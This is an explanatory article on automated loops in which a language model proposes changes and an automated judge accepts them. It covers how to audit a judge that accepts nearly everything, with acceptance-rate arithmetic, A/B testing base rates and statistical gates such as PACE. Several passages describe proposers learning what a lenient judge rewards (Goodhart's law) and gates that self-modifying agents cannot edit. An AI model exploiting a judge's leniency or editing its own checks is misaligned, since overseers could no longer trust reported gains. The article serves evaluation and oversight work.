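# When an automated judge accepts every change: what it signals and how to audit the judge

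## How a loop of proposals and verdicts works

Developers now improve many AI systems with a loop that runs largely without them. A program, usually a large language model, proposes a change to the system, such as a new wording of its instructions or an edit to its code. The changed version is called the candidate, and the current best version is the incumbent. An automated judge, often a second language model, compares the two and gives a verdict. The loop keeps the change if the verdict favors the candidate, then starts again. Developers use these loops because a model can write and grade candidates all night, while a person who had to read the outputs before approving each change would hold up the process.

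Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, divide such a loop into a solver that does the work, a proposer that writes changes to the solver, and a gate that decides whether to accept them. They observe that researchers have studied the proposer much more than the gate. *SAGE* (2026) starts from the same observation and proposes a stricter gate.

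Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant, a language model that answers messages by following a prompt, which is a page of instructions about tone, company policy and what to do when it cannot help. A loop rewrites that prompt, trying 60 candidates and accepting 58. Meanwhile, the judge's mean score for the assistant's replies rises from 6.1 to 8.7 out of 10.

### One round, step by step

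The proposer starts the round by reading the current prompt, perhaps along with some replies that scored badly, and writing a new version. It might add an instruction to apologise before explaining a delay. In the *PACE* experiments (ZayxShawn, 2026), a separate language model suggested one edit per round, which could add, rewrite, delete or merge instructions.

The candidate and the incumbent then both run on the development set, a collection of cases that the loop usually reuses in every round. For the support assistant, these would be past customer messages. Some messages are easier than others, so both versions get the same ones to keep either from scoring higher by luck. ZayxShawn's loop used 40 school mathematics problems as its development set. The acceptance rule's decisions were later checked on an audit set, a separate pool of 120 problems that the rule never used.

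Next the judge grades the outputs. Around it sits the harness, the code that runs the cases, extracts a number or a preference from whatever text the judge produces, and computes the overall result. An acceptance rule turns that result into a decision. The commonest rule is very simple. If ŝ(c) stands for the mean score of version c on the development set, the loop accepts the candidate exactly when

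ŝ(candidate) > ŝ(incumbent).

ZayxShawn calls this the greedy rule and describes it as near-universal, but some loops use other rules. In *Self-Evolving Agents*, an OpenAI tutorial by Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues (2025), the loop keeps rewriting until the combined score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.8, and alerts an engineer if it runs out of attempts. In *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), the gate rejects a candidate if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, or if its running cost exceeds 1.5 times the incumbent's. A gain above 0.3 goes to a human for review, because a jump that large should be checked before anyone relies on it.

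The average step in the support assistant's loop would not have triggered that review. The loop's total rise of 2.6 points over 58 acceptances averages about 0.045 points each on the ten-point scale. Converted to Ganesan's scale, that is roughly a seventh of the margin that Ganesan's gate treats as noise.

At the end of each round, an accepted candidate becomes the incumbent; after a rejection, the old incumbent stays. A bad change, once accepted, remains in the system as part of what later candidates must beat, which may make their task easier. The verdicts also affect what the proposer tries next, since it builds on whatever survived. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, point out that a keep-or-discard rule amounts to greedy hill-climbing. In the later phases of their run, the agent wrote every proposal as an extension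 of the current champion and never went back to a discarded branch.

Gao and colleagues define the gate's target as Δ = J(candidate) − J(incumbent), the real difference between two versions, where J(θ) is the expected score of a version θ over all the tasks it might meet. A development set gives only an estimate of Δ, and a small set gives a poor one. More cases can't correct for a flawed judge, because J is itself an average of the judge's scores. If the judge gives high scores to warm, confident replies that misstate the refund policy, the true Δ can be positive while customers are worse off.

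### Where such loops run

Prompt optimisation is the method most similar to the support example. Kwatra and colleagues rewrite the prompt of an assistant that summarises technical documents for drug regulators, using about 70 sections of one such document as cases. Once a new prompt reaches the target score, it replaces the old one and becomes the starting point for further rewriting.

Other loops let an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) rewrite more of itself. Ganesan's system edits its own prompts, tools, stored lessons and procedure for proposing edits. The scorers and the gate sit in a part of the software that the agent cannot write to, so that it cannot change its own grade. The system tried once to adopt a playbook it had written, and the gate rejected the playbook because of its cost.

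Automated research applies the same pattern to experiments. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) define "autoresearch" as proposing changes to machine-learning code, running full training jobs, and keeping the changes that improve the metric. The name comes from a software repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes an agent in that repository that works unattended overnight, editing training code, running a fixed-length experiment, and keeping or discarding the edit.

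Safdar and Saadeldin ran a loop of this kind for about ten weeks on the design of an image-recognition model, using measured accuracy as the gate. The loop accepted 36% of the first 42 proposals and 38% of the next batch, after the agent gained access to the research literature. It accepted 32% on a harder data set and 2 of 18 proposals on ImageNet, a large standard benchmark. *TDAD* (2026) reports a similar rate, 4 acceptances in 15 rounds, for a loop that used software tests and a benchmark to judge changes to a coding tool.

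Compared with these, 58 out of 60 looks odd, though a support prompt may have more easy gains left than an image model. Phoenix offers an innocent explanation in *The Evaluator-Optimizer Loop*, a practitioner's post, which is that early win rates are high because the first incumbent is easy to beat. Safdar and Saadeldin's log partly supports this, since 9 of their first 13 proposals succeeded but only 6 of the next 29 did. But their easy period ended quickly, whereas the support loop was still accepting nearly everything at its sixtieth candidate.

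### Kinds of judge

A judge can grade one output at a time or compare two. The support assistant's judge gives each reply a mark out of 10, and the harness averages the marks. A comparing judge sees both versions' replies to the same message and names the better one. The candidate's win rate is the share of messages on which its reply won, and a typical rule accepts the candidate if that rate is above 50%. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) built a prompt-optimising loop on such comparisons in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*. They prefer comparisons because a model's absolute marks are hard to calibrate, since a 7 on one occasion need not mean the same as a 7 on another.

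A model comparing two replies may favour whichever comes first, so Wu and colleagues shuffle the order of the outputs. Knowing which version is new could also sway a verdict. The comparison tool in Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* shows the judging agents outputs from two versions of an agent's written instructions without telling them which is which.

Judges also differ in what they compare an output with. A language model given only a list of criteria must decide what a good answer is. If it also has a reference answer, it has the easier job of spotting differences. Wu and colleagues use both methods. Their loop chooses between prompts without references. For open-ended questions, a judge that sees the reference answer then grades the winning prompt from 1 to 5.

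Some graders don't rely on a model's opinion. ZayxShawn's loop compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and the loop in *TDAD* reverts any change that fails its unit tests, small programs that check whether the code still does what it should. Such graders are cheap to run and repeatable, but each checks only what someone thought to encode. Kwatra and colleagues use four graders for summaries: a check that chemical names from the source appear in the summary, a check on length, a measure of textual similarity, and a language model that scores the summary against written criteria. Their length check gives full marks to any summary of 80 to 120 words, regardless of content. The model is meant to catch what the other three miss. A language model would do most of the grading for a support assistant, where no single reply is the correct one.

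### What a judge can get right and wrong

Whatever its kind, a judge that decides on a candidate can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate really is better | correct acceptance | missed improvement |
| Candidate is no better | false accept | correct rejection |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the top row that the judge accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of the bottom row that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0.

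Suppose 58 of the 60 support prompts really were improvements, and the judge accepted those and rejected the other two. Its TPR and TNR are then both 100%. Now suppose only 20 were improvements, and the judge accepted all of them along with 38 of the other 40. Its TPR is still 100%, but its TNR is 5%. The log shows "58 of 60" in both cases, because the loop records only the judge's verdicts (the table's columns), not whether each candidate really was better (its rows). The acceptance rate depends on both the judge's rates and the share of candidates that really are better, and measuring the TNR requires candidates already known to be bad.

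Here, a false accept is an accepted candidate that is no better than the incumbent, ties included. ZayxShawn likewise counts an acceptance as false when accuracy on the audit set stays level or falls, and as harmful only when it falls. Gao and colleagues object only to losses at least as large as a tolerance, ε.

The table applies to single replies as well as to whole candidates, and a judge may do well on one and badly on the other. Averaging over many messages can reduce the effect of an occasional wrong mark, but it can also hide a real fault. *SAGE* objects to the greedy rule because an edit can raise the average while breaking cases that the system already handled. For example, a rewritten support prompt might make most replies a little friendlier and a few of them wrong about refunds, and its mean score would still go up.

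### The same verdict again, or the right verdict

Teams often check a judge by running it twice. If the verdicts match, the judge is reliable, but the verdicts may still be wrong, so this check does not establish the judge's validity.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language-model judges and measured both properties for 16 of them. The small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. It was also the most swayed by position. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts. On a benchmark of objectively correct and incorrect answers, its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.289. A judge can be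 both repeatable and biased because one that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly.

Agreement among several judges is no safer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people grade legal reasoning about human-rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale), yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The correlations may be weak partly because the people barely agreed, which makes their average an unreliable standard. Still, the models' agreement came from something they shared with each other but not with the people.

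In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged and change its verdict when an edit alters that quality. Earlier tests, they argue, covered only the first requirement, which a judge that always gives the same verdict would pass. They tested seven judges on both requirements. The judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits mattered. With thresholds set so that the judges kept their verdicts on at least 90% of the harmless edits, the verdict changed on only about 32% of the edits that should have changed it. The judges were worse at detecting increases in a claim's certainty than increases in its breadth. Support replies are not scientific claims, but changing "your refund should arrive by Friday" to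 "your refund will arrive by Friday" is the kind of edit those judges tended to miss.

A judge's validity also depends on the task. Wu and colleagues took questions on which two prompts had led to different answers and measured how often the judge chose the correct one. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, chose correctly 89% of the time on object-tracking puzzles but 59% on geometry, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, scored 98% and 87%. A team that had tested Llama only on object tracking would have had little reason to expect its weak performance on geometry.

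### Where 58 acceptances can come from

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a chain of accepted updates can raise the measured score in every round while the true score falls. The support loop's 58 acceptances and its rise from 6.1 to 8.7 could therefore have several explanations. The first prompt may have been poor and the proposer good, in which case customers really are getting better answers. Worthless changes may have been accepted because of small random differences in the marks. The harness may be broken, for instance by counting unreadable verdicts as wins. Or the judge may be too lenient, either from the start or because the proposer has learned what it rewards. The latter is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure under heavy optimisation stops tracking its target. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same run.

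## What a near-total acceptance rate implies

The support loop's judge rejected only two of 60 candidates, so it caught at most two bad ones. The largest share of bad candidates it could have caught depends on how many the proposer wrote.

### The arithmetic of acceptance

Let q be the true improvement rate, the share of candidates that really are better than the incumbent they faced. The judge accepts a fraction TPR of those. It rejects a fraction TNR of the others, so it accepts 1 − TNR of them. Adding the two groups gives the acceptance rate:

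A = q·TPR + (1 − q)·(1 − TNR).

Rejections come from the same two groups, so 1 − A = q·(1 − TPR) + (1 − q)·TNR. The first term cannot be negative, which means that the second can be no larger than 1 − A. Dividing by 1 − q gives an upper bound on the true negative rate:

TNR ≤ (1 − A) / (1 − q).

For the support loop, the acceptance rate A is 58/60, or 0.967. Suppose 30% of the candidates, 18 of the 60, were real improvements. The judge then rejected at most two of the other 42, or about 5%. If one of the two candidates it rejected was a real improvement, it rejected only one of the 42.

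The same bound also gives a minimum success rate for the proposer if we assume how strict the judge is. A judge that rejects 90% of bad candidates could have accepted this many only if at least 96% of the candidates were real improvements, so at most about two in the whole run were bad. Anyone who believes this judge is strict must therefore also believe that the proposer hardly ever fails.

The company presumably cares most about the changes it has already adopted. The share of accepted changes that are real improvements is q·TPR/A. Since TPR is at most 1, that share is at most q/A, or 1.03q for this loop. If 30% of the proposals were real improvements, then at most 31% of the accepted changes are. Adopting every proposal without a judge would have given the company almost the same mix.

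The table below gives the share of accepted changes that are real for several values of q and TNR, with the resulting acceptance rate in parentheses. It assumes that the judge accepts every good candidate (TPR = 1).

| True improvement rate (q) | TNR 5% | TNR 50% | TNR 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% (95.5%) | 18% (55%) | 53% (19%) |
| 30% | 31% (96.5%) | 46% (65%) | 81% (37%) |
| 50% | 51% (97.5%) | 67% (75%) | 91% (55%) |
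| 90% | 90% (99.5%) | 95% (95%) | 99% (91%) |

### Why the log needs a second measurement

The log gives only A, which is not enough to solve for the formula's three unknowns. In the table, a 30% improvement rate with a TNR of 5% would give 58 acceptances out of 60, of which 31% would be real improvements. A 90% improvement rate with a TNR of 50% would give 57 acceptances, of which 95% would be real improvements.

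Companies that run A/B tests have the same problem. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users see either the old or the new version of a product, and the company compares how the two groups behave. Its record of wins mixes real improvements with false ones. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, explain how to work out the mixture, and Kohavi, in a comment on the online copy, solves for the share of useless changes. In the terms used here, the solution is

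q = (A + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

A team can calculate q by measuring the judge's TPR and TNR on candidates of known quality. If the support judge rejected 90% of bad candidates, the proposer would have been right about 96% of the time, and the team would not need to worry about the high acceptance rate.

When the judge is very lenient, small differences in TNR greatly change the result. With TPR at 1, a TNR of 3.3% implies that none of the support candidates were real improvements, while 5% implies that 33% were and 10% implies that 67% were. A test on a few dozen bad candidates can't distinguish 5% from 10%. It can show that the judge is nearly useless as a filter, but the team then needs to estimate q directly by checking a random sample of the accepted candidates on fresh cases.

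### How little a short run proves

The bound holds exactly for the 60 candidates in the log because it comes only from counting them. Any claim about how the judge will treat future candidates has to allow for chance.

A judge that has accepted 20 out of 20 candidates may still reject some in the long run, even though putting A = 1 into the bound gives a TNR of zero. If the rounds are independent, a judge with a long-run rejection rate of r accepts 20 in a row with probability (1 − r)^20. That probability is 12% when r is 10%, and it falls to 5% only when r reaches about 14%. By the usual 95% standard, 20 straight acceptances are therefore compatible with any rejection rate up to about 14%. If 30% of candidates are real improvements, the judge might reject as many as 20% of the bad ones. Lowering the limit on r to 5% takes 59 acceptances in a row.

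The same allowance changes the figures for the support loop, but the judge still looks too lenient. Two rejections in 60 are compatible with a long-run rejection rate of about 10%. At a 30% improvement rate, the judge would then reject at most about 14% of bad candidates instead of 5%. If the judge rejects 90% of bad candidates, the improvement rate needed to explain the results falls from 96% to 89%.

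### How often proposed changes really help

The conclusion now depends on q, and A/B testing offers the longest record of how often apparently good ideas work. Kohavi and colleagues collected success rates of about 33% at Microsoft as a whole, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. They call these ballpark figures because the companies count successes differently and nobody knows the true rates. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 250 search experiments at Airbnb raised bookings per visitor by 6% in total, at an average of 0.3% per success. That implies roughly 20 successes, or 8%, which matches the earlier Airbnb figure.

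With rates this low, even a strict gate lets in many false improvements. A standard A/B test wrongly declares a useless change a winner 2.5% of the time and detects a real improvement 80% of the time, so its TNR is 97.5% and its TPR is 80%. At Airbnb's success rate, such a test would accept about 9% of changes, and 26% of those would be false. At Microsoft's, it would accept 28%, with 6% false. If the test detected only 20% of real improvements, the false share at Airbnb's success rate would rise to 59%, because the test would accept fewer real improvements and just as many useless changes.

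Many failed ideas do harm. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report in slides on experiments at Microsoft that a third of ideas helped, a third made no detectable difference and a third made things worse. If the 60 support prompts had followed that pattern, 20 would have been harmful, and the judge would have accepted at least 18 of them.

These companies were changing mature products in which earlier teams had already made the easy improvements. A first-draft support prompt should be easier to improve. Automated loops may be a better guide, although the acceptance rates in their logs only approximate q. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful optimisations, about 3%. VentureBeat describes those 20 as improvements that carried over to larger models, so the loop may have kept more than 20 changes. By contrast, Ji and Ding found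 that 70% of changes in the first two iterations raised the measured score in public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind leading machine-learning papers.

The closest comparison to a loop that rewrites prompts is a system whose agents write their own instructions. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on tasks involving apps, a command line, and airline and retail conversations. When an agent ran into trouble, it could write itself a new rule of behaviour. The rule became permanent only if it passed a gate that the agent could not edit, and 1,244 of the 2,306 proposed rules (54%) passed.

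Where it could, this gate replayed up to three failed sessions and up to two "protected" cases, which had scored well on at least some measures, with the new rule in force. The rule had to raise the relevant score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one failed session, without lowering any measured score by that much in any replayed session. Replay led to 383 refusals, 172 because the rule had not fixed the original failure and 211 because it had improved the failure but damaged something that used to work.

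Those 211 rules show how much the acceptance rate depends on what the gate checks. The gate accepted 420 other rules after replay, or 52% of those it decided this way. If it had checked only the original failure, it would also have accepted the 211, raising the rate to 79% for the same proposals. A support judge that credits a friendlier apology but misses a newly broken refund answer would inflate its acceptance rate in the same way.

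When replay was unavailable, the gate used a weaker trial. It checked whether the original failure became rarer over the next three sessions, and it did not test protected cases. On Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, this was the only trial available, and the gate promoted all 70 rules. Those promotions are not evidence that the gate would have stopped a bad rule. The rules may still have been good. The agents' average scores there were higher with the system than without it, but ten tasks are too few to be sure.

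Even the 54% may overstate how many rules were real improvements, since two protected cases cover few of the possible side effects. In one run on the app tasks, the average number of rules in force grew from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last, and each rule had passed the gate individually. Over the same period, the agent's score fell from 0.017 above an unmodified agent's to 0.016 below it.

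Taking each of these rates as a stand-in for q gives the following limits for the support judge, before any allowance for luck.

| Setting | Rate used for q | Largest share of bad candidates the judge can have rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb search, A/B tests | 8% | 3.6% |
| Bing, A/B tests | 15% | 3.9% |
| Microsoft, A/B tests | 33% | 5.0% |
| Rules that agents wrote for themselves | 54% | 7.2% |
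| AutoSOTA, first two iterations | 70% | 11% |

The choice among these rates makes little difference, because even at the most generous of them, the judge accepted at least 16 of 18 bad candidates. A real rate above 96% is possible, but it would be far outside this record, and Kohavi and colleagues advise treating such results with suspicion. They cite Twyman's law, by which any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. In later work, they doubted a study of 919 website visits that had found that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements raised clicks by 55%, because the effects they had seen in thousands of experiments rarely exceeded 2 or 3%. They repeated the comparison on three websites, each with about two million users or more, and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

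### Innocent explanations and how to check them

A loop may nonetheless have a high acceptance rate for good reasons, and a team can test each of them fairly cheaply.

A judge may accept nearly every change because the first prompt was so poor that almost any sensible edit would have helped. In Safdar and Saadeldin's image-model project, the first accepted change added a standard component that the original design lacked and raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, about 80% of the total gain on the first data set. The average gain per accepted change was 5.7 points over the first six proposals, 0.3 over the next seven and 0.17 after that. In the AutoSOTA logs, Ji and Ding found that the share of helpful changes fell from 70% to 43% by the sixth iteration, while the average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

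Easy gains should therefore run out, which a team can check by comparing the acceptance rates of early and late candidates. In the support loop, at least 18 of the last 20 candidates still won. The team can also restart the loop from a prompt that an experienced staff member has written carefully. If the judge still accepts nearly everything, the original starting prompt was not the reason for the high acceptance rate. A falling rate would not show that the judge is reliable, however, because the rate can also fall when scores near the top of a ten-point scale leave less room for higher ones.

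Some loops discard weak proposals before the judge's formal verdict, which raises q among those that remain. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi notes that features competitors have already tested and released succeed more often than a company's own untested ideas. Ji and Ding built a filter into their loop, called Rehearse. The agent writes five proposals, a language model compares every pair in both orders, and only the proposal with the most wins goes on to a full training run.

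The contents of each batch limit how much filtering can help. If 30% of proposals are real improvements and each is good or bad independently, even a perfect filter choosing from batches of five would send the gate a real improvement in only 83% of rounds, because the other batches contain none. Reaching 96% would take batches of ten, again with a perfect filter. Real filters make mistakes, and they may get worse as the run goes on. Ji and Ding tested judges on pairs of proposals with known outcomes. The judges picked the better proposal 83% of the time at the start of a run but only 57% after three or more accepted changes, even though they gave a definite verdict more often. Showing them the results of similar past attempts brought the figure back to 83%.

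To check this explanation, the support team should recompute the acceptance rate with the discarded drafts counted as rejections. It should also send a random sample of those drafts to the gate. If the gate accepts them at the usual rate, the filter does not explain the high acceptance rate. This test matters most when the same model both filters the drafts and judges them at the gate, since it will tend to approve whatever it already preferred, good or bad.

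A near-total acceptance rate may mean that the changes are very small. A cautious edit may be likely to help a little and unlikely to do much damage. Engineers have long known this from evolution strategies, search methods that make random changes to a design and keep the ones that improve it. Ingo Rechenberg, one of their inventors, proposed the one-fifth success rule in the 1970s. If more than one change in five succeeds, the search should take larger steps, and if fewer do, smaller ones. Rechenberg based the rule on two simplified mathematical landscapes, where progress was fastest when about 27% of steps succeeded in one and 18% in the other. A higher success rate meant that the steps were too small and each success brought little improvement.

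By that rule, a loop that accepts 97% of its candidates should be making much bolder edits. The support loop's average gain of 0.045 points per acceptance is consistent with its edits being too small. But small edits alone don't explain a 97% acceptance rate, because on a smooth landscape a tiny random step leads uphill only about half the time. To do much better, the proposer must also pick uphill directions more often than chance. A language model that has just read a batch of bad replies may be able to do that, though Airbnb's engineers also chose their direction, and their successes were small and rare. With very small differences, the verdicts may also be due to chance.

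The check is to ask the proposer for larger edits, such as rewriting half the prompt at once, and see whether the acceptance rate falls. The rate fell in one short stretch of the image-model project. Safdar and Saadeldin describe seven proposals that mostly adjusted training settings, of which the loop accepted five for small gains. Both rejected proposals tried to push the learning rate, which controls how fast the model changes during training, beyond a value that had already worked. If the support judge approves drastic rewrites as readily as changes to a single sentence, small steps don't explain its approvals.

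### When the loop accepts nothing

A test can also become useless by leading the judge to reject every change. *When Your Benchmark Scores 100%* (Bob, 2026) describes a loop that tried to improve a coding assistant on a set of 16 tests. After the assistant passed all of them, the loop kept running for 11 days without accepting a change. In 31 of 35 logged attempts, the candidate scored a perfect 1.0 but was rejected because the current version had the same score. The monitoring page listed the system as healthy throughout because it checked only that experiments were running.

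The acceptance formula also covers this case. Because A is at least q·TPR, the true positive rate is at most A/q. When A is zero and some candidates are real improvements, TPR must also be zero. The assistant may have been improving in ways that the 16 tests could not measure. Bob responded with a harder set of 19 tests and proposed an alarm that goes off when the last ten attempts all scored the maximum and were all rejected.

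Near-total acceptance and near-total rejection can come from the same fault. Bob's loop required a candidate to beat the incumbent's score. If a candidate had only needed to match that score, all 31 of those ties would have counted as wins. A team with a suspiciously high acceptance rate should therefore check how its loop handles ties and how many of its acceptances were ties.

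## How chance alone gets changes accepted

A candidate can also win by luck. Two equally good prompts will usually get slightly different mean scores on a small development set, and the greedy rule accepts the candidate whenever its score happens to be higher. ZayxShawn compares a loop that applies this rule hundreds of times to p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on one data set and keeps whatever looks significant. The greedy rule sets no limit, even for a single test, on how often it may find a difference that isn't there. A careful researcher sets that limit in advance and tightens it as the number of tests grows.

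### What noise alone produces

If all versions are equally good, the judge doesn't favour new ones, and ties are rare, the acceptance rate depends on what each candidate has to beat.

Some loops get new measurements of both versions in every round, because they draw new cases or the replies and marks vary from run to run. By chance alone, the candidate then comes out ahead half the time. In 60 rounds such a loop would accept about 30 candidates, and the chance of accepting 58 or more is about 1 in 600 trillion.

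The acceptance rate rises if the proposer writes several drafts per round and only the highest-scoring one competes with the incumbent. With k drafts, there are k + 1 equally good versions, each with the same chance of the top score, so the loop accepts a draft in k/(k + 1) of rounds. That is 83% for five drafts and 97% for 29.

Other loops store the incumbent's score and never measure it again, so a lucky score remains the one to beat. The first candidate has a 1 in 2 chance of beating it. The second must beat two earlier scores and has a 1 in 3 chance, and the hundredth has a 1 in 101 chance. These chances add up to about 4 acceptances in 100 candidates. Blum and Hardt (2015) reason the same way in *The Ladder* about random entries in a machine-learning competition. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries.

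| What the candidate must beat | Drafts per round | Acceptances expected in 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, measured afresh | 1 | 30 (50%) |
| Incumbent, measured afresh | 5 | 50 (83%) |
| Incumbent, measured afresh | 29 | 58 (97%) |
| Stored best score | 1 | 3.7 (6%) |
| Stored best score | 5 | 4.4 (7%) |

Coarse scores produce more ties, which change these rates. If two equally good prompts get different results on 8 of 40 problems graded right or wrong, they tie 27% of the time, with each solving four of the 8. A loop that scores both prompts afresh for each comparison would then accept 36% of such candidates if it requires a higher score, and 64% if it counts ties as wins.

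Apart from ties, noise can bring a loop close to total acceptance only if the loop both picks from many drafts and remeasures the incumbent. The support team can check its code for both steps. If the proposer wrote no drafts beyond the 60 candidates, the loop did not pick among drafts, and noise would have produced about 30 acceptances at most.

Chance is an even worse explanation for the rising score. If a loop remeasures the incumbent each round, a prompt that scored well by luck tends to score lower the next time, so the scores stay roughly flat. If the loop stores the best score instead, that score can only rise, but chance raises it slowly. Suppose chance gives each message's mark a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so that a prompt's mean score over 36 messages has a standard deviation of about 0.25. The luckiest of 61 equally good prompts would then score about 0.6 points above the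 average, while the support loop's score rose by 2.6.

The small size of the gains is also evidence that chance does not explain the run. The loop gained an average of 0.045 points per acceptance. If that were a candidate's real advantage in the judge's marks, and both scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the candidate would win only about 55% of the time. Winning 97% of the time would require a standard deviation about fourteen times smaller. Something must therefore have raised the marks steadily, whether better prompts, a fault in the harness or a judge that favours new versions, though a few of the 58 acceptances may still have been lucky.

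### How a reused development set preserves luck

Luck can inflate a loop's score even when the acceptance rate is low. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in loops where small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions by answer type, sorting bank customers' messages by purpose, and solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current one on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 items. Hu and Tang checked the results on 600 other items.

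With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the other items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, loops with 16 items raised their own score by 12.5 points, but real accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

The gap comes from the winner's curse: the option that scores best tends to have been lucky as well as good. A candidate that is worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the measurement noise still wins 16% of the time, and when it wins, it appears about half a standard deviation better on average. Choosing the best of several drafts strengthens the effect.

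A better starting prompt did not remove the problem. When Hu and Tang restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that already worked well, the reported gains in loops with 16 items were 12.5 points on the questions and 14.1 on the bank messages. But real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the questions and did not change on the bank messages.

Reusing a development set inflates the score but tends to lower the acceptance rate, since later candidates must beat an incumbent whose score already includes some luck. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. In runs with 256 items, 61% of first-round candidates scored above the incumbent, but only 1.7% did so in rounds 11 to 20. Lock-in may explain only part of that fall, because clear improvements became scarce almost as quickly, with the share of candidates that were better by more than 1.8 points on the 600 other items falling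 from 32% to 2.3%. Across the main experiments, the greedy rule accepted a change in 12 to 54 of every 160 rounds (about 8% to 34%), depending on the task and the number of items. A loop that had merely overfitted to a reused development set would probably show a rate in that range, far below 97%.

These experiments also give a better estimate of the true improvement rate for prompt rewriting than the comparisons with A/B tests do. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent. At those rates, the support judge can have rejected at most 3.5 to 5.5% of its bad candidates. But the models were small, and a stronger proposer working on a longer prompt might produce improvements more often.

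### How often the greedy rule accepts worthless edits

ZayxShawn's PACE experiments, published in June 2026, counted the worthless changes directly. They used the 40 development and 120 audit problems mentioned earlier and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

In the first set of runs, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it would bring a large real gain. Over five runs with different random seeds, the greedy rule accepted about three edits per run. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 42% of those edits were false accepts, and 33% made accuracy worse. The figures for the 3-billion-parameter model were 30% and 10%. The smallest model was excluded because it could not solve the problems even without the harmful instruction.

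The second set offered no large gain. The models answered with some randomness, so the same prompt could score differently each time. Over three runs per model, the greedy rule accepted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false accepts. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the larger two showed no clear change.

An audit of 120 problems can mislabel individual edits. It would count slightly more than half of truly equal edits as false, because an exact tie counts against the edit. The higher rates in these runs suggest that many of the accepted edits either left the audit score unchanged or lowered it. ZayxShawn does not report how many rounds each run lasted, so the counts can't be converted into acceptance rates. They do suggest that the incumbent's score varied between rounds, because with a stored best score, noise would produce an average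 of 13 acceptances only after more than half a million candidates.

The evidence that greedy loops collect worthless edits is stronger than the evidence that those edits do lasting damage. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss of accuracy in their exploratory runs, but not when they repeated the experiment with a plan fixed in advance.

### A test that works by betting

PACE replaces the greedy rule with a test. Both versions answer the same problems, and the test counts only those that exactly one version gets right, called discordant pairs. If the two versions are equally good, the candidate should be right on half of them.

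The test keeps a running total called wealth, which starts at 1. It multiplies the wealth by 1.5 for each discordant pair the candidate wins and by 0.5 for each one it loses. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the cases run out first, the loop rejects the candidate.

A candidate with no losses needs eight wins, because seven bring the wealth only to 17.1, which is not enough, and the eighth brings it to 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins, because nine leave the wealth at 19.2.

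The threshold of 20 limits false accepts to 5% of equal candidates. An equal candidate is as likely to win as to lose, and the multipliers for a win and a loss, 1.5 and 0.5, average to 1, so the average wealth of equal candidates stays at 1. Wealth can never be negative, so if more than one equal candidate in 20 reached a wealth of 20, they alone would push the average above 1. The limit therefore holds even though the test checks the total after every pair and stops as soon as it reaches 20. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone checks it this way.

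In the runs with a harmful instruction, PACE accepted one real improvement per run and nothing else. In the runs without a large gain, it accepted fewer than one edit per run. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule, because it could stop early.

PACE's strictness makes it miss small gains. In a version of the experiment where the available gain was only about 18 points, PACE obtained 14 on average, or 78%. The greedy rule obtained all 18, although 17% of the edits it accepted were false. Small gains are especially hard to detect with a set of 40 problems, because PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, or a measured gain of 20 percentage points on the whole set.

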